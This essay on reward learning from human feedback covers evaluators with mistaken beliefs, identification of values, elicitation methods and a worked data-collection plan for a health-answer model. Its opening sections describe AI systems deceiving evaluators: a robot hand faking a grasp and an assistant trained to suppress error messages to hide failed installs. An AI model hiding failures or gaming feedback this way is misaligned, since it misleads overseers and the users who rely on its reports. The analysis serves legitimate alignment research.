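In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it. Evaluators approved these attempts because they wanted the hand to grasp the ball and mistakenly believed that it had.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of feedback. An evaluator sees an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about what the system did. The evaluator then chooses between two observations by the softmax rule, based on the expected value of each under that belief. Standard training instead treats the choice as a judgment of what the system actually did.

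One of their examples is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Before trying, it can switch off error messages. Here are the possible results once the driver is in place, using their values and a penalty of 5 for hiding a failure:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rival value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, messages on | Two successes | 11 | 1 |
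| CUDA installed, messages off | Two successes | 11 | 21 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA failed, messages off | One success | −9 | −9 |
| CUDA failed, messages on | One success and an error | −4 | −4 |

Suppose an evaluator sees a log with only one success and thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The log's expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is better than the −4 for an honest error message. Standard training therefore teaches the assistant to switch off error messages. An evaluator who put the chance above 50% would prefer the honest error.

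Even if the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe and allows for it, the developer can't use the feedback to tell the true values from the rival ones. Both kinds of successful installation produce the same log, so evaluators' choices reveal only the average value of the two, weighted by how likely evaluators think each one is. If they consider the two equally likely, that average is 11 in both columns. But if CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to leave the messages on under the true values and to switch them off under the rival ones.

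Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback identifies the value of every run, up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if every change in rewards that alters the relative values of runs also alters the relative expected values of the observations under the evaluator's beliefs.

This condition can hold even when evaluators see only part of what happens. In a second example, an assistant installs Python and then may install NumPy, an add-on. The log looks the same whether it stopped after Python or quietly installed NumPy as well. But a run's value is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and some of the same steps appear in other runs with distinctive logs. Those runs determine enough of the rewards to give the value of both ambiguous runs.

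In four tests with simulated evaluators, an algorithm given the evaluators' beliefs found the best policy three times, while the standard algorithm never did. In one of the three successes, the feedback left the evaluators' values ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

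### Modelling what evaluators believe

People rarely assign a probability to each thing a system might have done, and a developer could hardly write all those probabilities down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. The evaluator's score is the total value of the features they believe are present.

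Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 4 and a security flaw at −10, and scores these three programs:

| Program | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, no flaw | Valid, no flaw | 4 |
| Valid, hidden flaw | Valid, no flaw | 4 |
| Valid, obvious flaw | Valid, flawed | −6 |

A reward function could give a flaw any value, even a positive one, and still fit the first two scores. The third score shows that the value is −10, because the evaluator noticed the flaw and took off 10 points. But the developer has to know that the evaluator missed the flaw in the second program. Otherwise the best fit to all three scores would value a flaw at −5, half its true weight.

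Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when feedback interpreted through it leaves no ambiguity about the value of any run. A model is complete if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believed they saw. So if a harmful feature can occur, evaluators generally have to notice it in at least one example. They can miss it in other examples, as they miss faults when correcting drafts, as long as the developer knows when they did.

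Since nobody knows an evaluator's exact features or beliefs, Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every pairing of true values and feedback that the other allows. If a developer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, any values that fit the feedback under that model give every run its correct value. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but can add ambiguity, and a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

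They propose building such a model from the internal features of a capable AI model:

1. Give the AI model only what the evaluator saw, and record its internal features.
2. Find the weights on those features that best predict the evaluator's scores.
3. Give the AI model the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to its features.

For this to work, the evaluator's concepts must be weighted sums of the AI model's features. Lang and Forré cite evidence that many human concepts are represented in roughly this way. The same sums must also reproduce the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. Withholding information from the AI model may be enough when evaluators lack that information, but when they see a flaw and fail to understand it, the model has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model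 to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version, but it is unclear whether a prompt would change the model's internal features as well as its answers.

The proposal is theoretical, and a developer can't validate it with evaluators' scores alone. A wrong model of evaluators' beliefs, combined with wrong values, can fit the scores perfectly, just as a wrong account of Fay's planning can fit everything she does. The developer needs other evidence of what evaluators believed.

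### Asking for probabilities

The most direct evidence of what people believe comes from asking them. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski argued that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities instead of assuming them, because many combinations of expectations and preferences can explain the same choices. Tsakas cites a 2008 study in which Delavande combined women's estimates of their chances of becoming pregnant with their contraceptive choices to infer how they valued the outcomes.

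If Gita says the chance of the side effect is 10%, her refusal shows that she rates its harm above 40. If Hal says 50%, his refusal shows only that he rates it above 8. Similarly, the developer could ask evaluators how likely it is that a log with one success hides a failure. But the answers wouldn't help with the two kinds of successful installation, because that ambiguity remains even when the developer knows evaluators' beliefs exactly.

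The method assumes that people can state their belief as a probability, report it honestly, and used that same probability when they chose. Paying for accuracy can make honest reporting worthwhile. For example, a developer could pay $1 minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% then expects to earn 79 cents by saying so and 75 cents by saying 50%.

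These payments can make reports less honest. In 2022 David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a widely used payment rule that should, in theory, reward honesty. Telling people about the incentives made their reports less truthful, and the errors tended towards the middle of the scale. A developer should therefore test a payment rule on questions with known probabilities before relying on it.

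Payments also bring back state-dependent utility. If Gita would need money twice as much after suffering the side effect, she would maximise her expected utility under the $1 rule by reporting 18% instead of 10%. Tsakas points out that almost all methods for eliciting beliefs assume that the value of money doesn't depend on the outcome. The assumption is reasonable for hired evaluators, who seldom care whether a stranger's log contains a hidden error, but not for patients.

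Tsakas's solution is to ask about a *proxy*, something related to the outcome that the person has no further reason to care about once they know the outcome. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife places separate bets on which he received, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each case, money has the same value to her whichever treatment he had, so her bets reveal her beliefs. Say she thinks there is a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and 30% if he doesn't. These average to the overall 50% only if recovery has two-thirds of the weight, so she thinks he has a two-thirds chance of recovering. By Bayes' rule, that chance is 53% if he got the placebo.

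The method assumes that, given his eventual health, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This is much weaker than the assumption it replaces, that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The method also requires that she believe the drug makes some difference.

### Changing what evaluators see

Showing evaluators more of what happened can remove ambiguity that remains after asking them what they believe. If the log showed whether the assistant had switched off error messages, evaluators could tell the two kinds of successful installation apart, and their choices could reveal how they valued each.

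This assumes that evaluators read and understand the extra material. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which evaluators who lacked time or expertise overrated misleading output from language models. But they also cite a study in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. The critiques have to be accurate, or they will introduce new mistaken beliefs.

Checking full records takes a lot of work, so a developer might show them to a random half of evaluators and give the rest the ordinary log. Suppose both groups also score the honest error message, which means the same thing to everyone and so can serve as a reference point. The group with full records gives stopping early a score 5 points above the error message and a hidden failure a score 5 points below it. The group with ordinary logs gives the one-success log a score 3 points above the error message. If the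 groups have the same values, 5 − 10 × (chance of a hidden failure) = 3, so the second group must think the chance is 20%. The developer can therefore learn both the evaluators' values and the second group's belief without asking anyone for a probability.

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves a more general result in which neither group has to see everything. Choices under two information treatments identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst knows how the information relates to the truth, a single treatment is enough. The theory assumes that people update their beliefs correctly, and Tsakas notes that it needs many independent observations. Collecting them is impractical for a one-off event such as an election, but developers who collect thousands of judgements of similar logs may have enough.

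Random assignment makes the groups' values similar on average, but doesn't stop the treatment from changing what evaluators pay attention to. Someone who has to read a thousand lines may start to penalise length. Both groups could also miss the same problems. If neither can recognise a security flaw, comparing them won't reveal how much either would mind one.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

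A user who has just received financial advice can only guess how it will turn out, but a year later they can judge what happened. Judging the advice then removes the ambiguity caused by wrong forecasts, at least for consequences that have already appeared.

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a faster version of this idea with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They showed evaluators a simulated outcome of following the advice before asking for their feedback. Training on that feedback aligned the chatbots with users' interests substantially better than training on immediate feedback, both in simulations and when people judged the results. Simulation avoids the wait, but an unrealistic simulation could produce misleading feedback.

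A user's rating of a single outcome can reflect luck instead of the quality of the advice. If a user is advised to put all their savings into a single share and it happens to pay off, they may rate the advice highly. The developer can correct for this by collecting ratings of many outcomes of similar advice, because their average reflects how often the advice fails instead of how often users expected it to fail. But if a disaster happens once in 10,000 cases, 10,000 follow-ups would include, on average, only one person who had experienced it.

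Using later judgements also means assuming that the outcome hasn't changed the person's values. Suppose Gita takes the drug, suffers the side effect, and after a year with it rates the harm at 20 instead of 50. She may have learned that it was less bad than she feared, or she may have adapted to it and come to want different things. Asking her before treatment to predict how she would rate the harm a year later would help tell these apart. If she predicted 20 but still rated the harm at 50, she foresaw that she would adapt and didn't think adapting made the harm less serious.

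## Drawing up a data-collection plan and checking it

Suppose a team is training a model to answer health questions. It has 12,000 comparisons, each from a different anonymous evaluator who read two answers to one question and picked the better one. It can also pay for another 3,000 minutes of evaluators' time, and it wants to know:

- whether removing dangerous errors from a few answers is worth more than improving the style of the rest;
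- whether evaluators disagree because they belong to distinct groups;
- whether evaluators miss factual errors.

All the figures for this team are illustrative, including how long each task takes.

### What the existing comparisons leave open

The team has built two new versions of the model. In every 20 answers, the safer version removes one dangerous error, and the better-written version improves the style of the other 19. In the existing comparisons, evaluators pick an answer without the dangerous error over one with it 90% of the time. That would happen if 80% of evaluators noticed the error and always picked the safer answer, while the other 20% guessed. The rate would be the same whether removing the error was worth 5 style improvements or 50, so the comparisons can't show which version is better.

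A package question can separate these cases. The evaluator reads an explanation of the dangerous error, sees a few examples of better style, and then chooses between removing the error and improving the style of a stated number of other answers. The team could instead ask how much evaluators would pay for each improvement, but that also depends on how rich they are. The package question assumes that evaluators take the stated number seriously and think about the harm to whoever receives the answer.

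Evaluators split evenly between blunt and reassuring answers. They may form two equal groups, one preferring each tone and choosing it 90% of the time, or everyone may choose each tone half the time. The cheapest way to tell which is true is to ask each person about tone twice, on different health questions, and link their two choices with a random code. The choices would match 82% of the time if there are two groups and 50% if there aren't. This assumes that each person's preference is the same for both questions and that their errors are independent.

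People's tastes could also vary smoothly, with no distinct groups. If the overall split is even and the distribution of people's chances of picking the blunt answer has a single peak, the match rate can't exceed two-thirds. It reaches two-thirds when those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A higher rate would be evidence of distinct groups.

Some evaluators should also judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If the team's evaluators are that inconsistent, a low match rate between different questions may reflect unstable judgements rather than tastes that depend on the question.

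When two answers are equally well written and one contains a minor factual error, evaluators pick the accurate one 55% of the time. Most of them may miss the error, or they may notice it and not mind. To find out which, the team can plant errors, so that it knows which answer is wrong, and show a random half of evaluators a one-line note pointing out the error. If evaluators with the note pick the accurate answer 90% of the time, they care about the error but usually miss it without help. If they still pick it only 55% of the time, they don't much mind the error. This assumes that the note informs evaluators without pressuring them, and that planted errors are as easy to miss as real ones.

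### Who writes the questions

If evaluators wrote their own health questions, the existing comparisons are also *confounded*, meaning that an unrecorded trait affects both the question someone asks and the answer they prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. If detailed answers win on niche topics, the team can't tell whether everyone wants detail on those topics or only the experts who ask about them do. The team can prevent this by assigning questions to evaluators at random.

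If random assignment is impossible, the team can record who is an expert and compare experts with experts and non-experts with non-experts. This requires *overlap*, meaning that each kind of person has some chance of judging each kind of question and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When every labeller saw only prompts that suited their own objective, all three reward models tested were less than 55% accurate at predicting choices on the other kind of prompt. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts. The model trained to ignore the type of prompt did better than the other two when there was some overlap, but it couldn't make up for having none.

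### Checking existing datasets

A public dataset may already contain some of the missing observations. The team should check whether it links each answer to an evaluator, how many options each question offered, and whether it includes ratings.

PRISM covers conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The table also includes MultiPref, the dataset in which Kaufmann and colleagues found response times unhelpful.

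| Dataset | Links answers to evaluators | Options per question | What else it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | Up to four at first, then two | Ratings from 1 to 100, and a survey of each person's background and values |
| MultiPref | Yes | Two | Strength of preference, and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Four | Written reasons for 44% of choices |

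Other datasets have discarded information that evaluators supplied. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of five evaluators' scores, though a later release added the individual scores. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences.

Community Alignment is the most useful of the three for studying groups. The median evaluator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Choosing among four answers also gives some of the information that ranking three does. In PRISM, people wrote their own opening prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that some aspects of identity were related to the topics people chose, so topic could confound comparisons between groups.

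None of the three datasets would answer all the team's questions. The team could use PRISM's ratings to rank answers to different prompts, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are noisy and harder to compare between people than rankings are. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so the ratings may not apply to longer medical advice. MultiPref records which answer an evaluator thought more truthful, but someone would have to check the facts to find the errors the evaluator missed. The team could use these datasets to look for groups with different tastes in tone, then test whether the same pattern appears in health answers.

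### Spending the 3,000 minutes

The team decides on a ten-minute session with randomly assigned questions. Each evaluator makes three two-minute comparisons, two of tone and one involving a planted error, and then answers a four-minute package question. The package question comes last because it explains a dangerous error, which might make evaluators more wary.

A pilot with 30 people takes 300 minutes and the main study with 240 people takes 2,400. The remaining 300 minutes are enough for 150 of the 240 to return three days later and repeat one comparison of tone.

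| Target | Two cases that fit the existing data | Missing observation | Assumption still needed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of removing a dangerous error | It is worth 5 style improvements, or 50 | Choices between removing the error and 5, 19 or 60 style improvements | Evaluators take the numbers seriously | 960 |
| Whether there are distinct groups | Two groups have opposite tastes, or everyone is undecided | Two linked answers per person, with some repeats | Tastes carry over between questions, and errors are independent | 1,260 |
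| Whether evaluators miss errors | They miss errors, or notice and don't mind | Choices with and without a note about the error | The note informs without pressuring | 480 |
| All three (pilot) | | A trial of the whole session | Pilot evaluators resemble the rest | 300 |

With a limited budget, asking each person for more responses would measure individual tastes better but leave fewer people in the study. Opocher (2026) analyses this trade-off in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, using a cash-transfer experiment in rural India where five entrepreneurs ranked each recipient's business skill. Given a limited budget, using two rankers per recipient and enrolling more recipients would have been better. The best number of responses per person may differ for health answers, but the pilot can provide the information for a similar calculation.

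### Testing the plan on simulated people

Before the pilot, the team should run the whole plan on simulated evaluators. For the question about tone, it can simulate 240 people from two opposed groups and 240 undecided people, then analyse both sets of answers as it would real ones. It should then repeat the test with 24,000 people in each case. If the two cases still give the same results, the questions probably can't separate them. If the results differ only in the larger simulation, the questions can separate the cases, but 240 people are too few.

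The plan passes here because, with 240 people, the standard error of the match rate is about 3 percentage points, so 82% and 50% are easy to tell apart. The team should also simulate people who don't fit its behaviour model, for example because they get tired, since even small errors in that model can matter.

The simulation needs to use the real answers that evaluators will see. If the model always writes in a reassuring tone, comparing two of its answers can't show who prefers bluntness. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with values when they surveyed 15,000 people. Many preferred answers reflecting traditional values, but when the researchers took four answers from a language model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

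They then simulated evaluators by having a language model choose answers according to a single value, such as tradition, and trained other models on those choices. When the choices were among the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen value little more than before. The researchers also had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values. When models were trained on choices among those answers, the simulated evaluators preferred them to their original versions about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that adding more evaluators wouldn't help if the answers never differ in the relevant way. It doesn't show that people would like the trained models, because the same simulated evaluators made the choices and scored the results.

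### Counting what the data can determine

A simulation compares only the cases someone thought to include, but a calculation using the *information matrix* can reveal others. This matrix measures how much the probabilities of the data change when each parameter (unknown number) changes slightly. Its *rank* is the number of independent parameter changes that the data can detect. Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak conditions, the data identify the parameters among nearby values if and only if the matrix is *nonsingular*, meaning its rank equals the number of parameters.

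Suppose evaluators compare three answers, A, B and C, and the team wants to estimate their scores and the amount of noise in evaluators' choices. This gives four parameters. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the gap between two scores divided by the noise. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the noise is 1, the log-odds change at these rates as each parameter increases:

| Comparison | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Noise |
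|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B with C | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A with C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the table has rank two, and so does the information matrix. The two undetectable changes are an equal increase in all three scores and a doubling of the scores and the noise together. For a single evaluator with constant noise, the team can therefore set C's score to 0 and the noise to 1, which leaves two parameters, the same number as the rank.

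The same calculation shows how many package sizes the team needs. If *e* is the value of removing the error, *s* is the value of one style improvement and *N* is the number of style improvements in the package, the log-odds of choosing to remove the error are *e* − *N* × *s*, with the noise set to 1. A single package size gives only one equation for the two unknowns. For example, a package of 19 would show whether removing the error is worth more than 19 style improvements, but not how much more. Packages of 5 and 60 together identify *e* and *s*. Adding a package of 19 lets the team test the model, because the three log-odds should fall on a straight line when plotted against *N*.

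As Lewbel explains, the rank test establishes only *local* identification, which rules out rival values close to the true ones but not distant ones. For example, an equation may have one positive and one negative solution, each with no other solution nearby. Sometimes theory can settle which is right. According to *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on the paper, a matrix that is nonsingular throughout the range of possible values also rules out distant rivals in a large class of models called the exponential family. The Bradley–Terry model belongs to this class once the zero point and the noise are fixed.

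### When the budget is too small

Full rank doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose removing the error is worth 30 style improvements, and each extra style improvement in a package lowers the log-odds of choosing to remove the error by 0.05:

| Style improvements in the package | Evaluators who choose to remove the error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78% |
| 18 | 65% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 60 | 18% |

Packages of 18 and 20 would identify the value of removing the error, as packages of 5 and 60 would, but 120 people per question are too few to estimate it reliably from them. The true difference between the shares for 18 and 20 is only about 2 percentage points, and the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 12. The estimated value of a style improvement could easily be zero or negative. Because the team divides by that estimate to get the value of removing the error, the result could be almost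 anything. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,800 people per package.

Lewbel calls a quantity *weakly identified* when unlimited data would determine it but the usual formulas give unreliable error bars at the available sample size. A quantity that is weakly identified with 100 people may therefore be fine with 1,000, whereas adding people never makes an unidentified quantity identified.

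Features that usually occur together cause a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated evaluators who valued both truthfulness and following instructions, and varied how closely the two features were correlated in the training data. They tested the reward models on answers where one feature tended to be high when the other was low. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. They describe this as a statistical problem, not a failure of identification, because the features sometimes differed and unlimited data would separate their effects. The health team has the same problem if its dangerous answers also tend to be badly written. Rewriting some of those answers in good style, while keeping the errors, would help more than collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

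A small team that relies on a theorem about unlimited data can therefore end up asking a question it has too little data to answer. Suppose each person's two answers about tone match 62.5% of the time. That fits two groups who pick the blunt answer 75% and 25% of the time, but also people whose chances of picking it are spread evenly between about 7% and 93%. Four linked answers per person would separate these cases in theory, since 46.9% of people would split three to one with two groups and 44.4% with the even spread. But telling them apart reliably would take about 2,500 people, or 20,000 minutes at eight minutes each. If the team has only 3,000 minutes, it should report that tastes vary and leave open whether there are distinct groups.

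### Why choosing questions cleverly may not help

In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next question. This can reduce weak identification. For example, an algorithm that started with packages of 18 and 20 could then try 5 and 60.

An algorithm that picks the questions can't help if none of the questions it is allowed to ask would distinguish the cases. Suppose the team thinks removing the dangerous error is equally likely to be worth 5 or 50 style improvements. If the algorithm can only ask evaluators to compare two answers to the same question, each possible choice has the same probability in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds then stay even, whichever pairs the algorithm picks and whatever the evaluators choose. The team has to let the algorithm ask package questions as well.

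### Making a decision with an identified set

The team may be able to choose a version without knowing exactly how much removing the error is worth. Suppose the package answers, after allowing for sampling error and doubts about the model, put that value between 10 and 40 style improvements. The better-written version is always worth 19, because it improves the style of 19 answers. The two ends of that range give these values and regrets:

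| True value of removing the error | Value of safer version | Value of better-written version | Regret of safer version | Regret of better-written version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 19 | 0 | 21 |

Worst-case regret, the most the team could lose by not choosing the other version, is 9 for the safer version and 21 for the better-written one. A team that wants to minimize it should therefore choose the safer version.

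The result depends on the decision rule. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, compares minimising worst-case regret with the *maximin* rule, which picks the option with the highest guaranteed value. Maximin would favour the better-written version, because its guaranteed value is 19 and the safer version's is 10. A team willing to assign probabilities could instead compare expected values. If every value from 10 to 40 were equally likely, the safer version would have an expected value of 25, and the team would choose it.

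Manski proves that when either of two options could be better, splitting between them always gives a lower worst-case regret than choosing one. The best share for the better-written version is 9 / (9 + 21), or 30%. If removing the error is worth 40, the average loss is 0.3 × 21 = 6.3, and if it is worth 10, the average loss is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. But 30% of users would then receive answers with dangerous errors. The team might reject that split despite its lower worst-case average loss, because the calculation lets many small improvements for others offset a large harm to one person.

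The same approach can measure how useful a dataset is for a particular decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines a dataset's *uninformativeness* as the worst-case loss that remains after making the best choice the data allow. In the paper's simulation, a person preferred one policy to another by 0.39, but six pieces of feedback narrowed the difference only to a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Estimating 0.2, the midpoint, limited the possible error to 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have led to an error twice as large.

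The health team can calculate this figure before and after collecting data. If the team knows only that removing the error is worth between 1 and 100 style improvements, choosing the safer version risks a loss of 18 and choosing the better-written version risks 81. Narrowing the range to 10–40 reduces the smaller risk from 18 to 9. The calculation can also work when the data are only ordinal. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) proves that when the data give only a range for each person's chance of benefiting from a treatment, the worst-case regret can be identified even though the actual regret can't.

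Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, propose choosing each question by how much it would reduce worst-case regret. Each question is whether a reward is above or below some number, and a developer can also pose it as a gamble like the one offered to Ana and Ben. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, this method produced near-optimal policies without a precise specification of the whole reward function.

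For the health team, the most useful number to ask about is 19. If removing the error is worth more than 19 style improvements, the safer version is better, and if it is worth less, the better-written version is. A reliable answer would reduce the worst-case regret to zero, even though the exact value would remain unknown. If the team only wanted to choose a version, it could give everyone the package of 19. But without the other two sizes, it couldn't distinguish someone who weighed the number carefully and chose safety from someone who always chooses safety.
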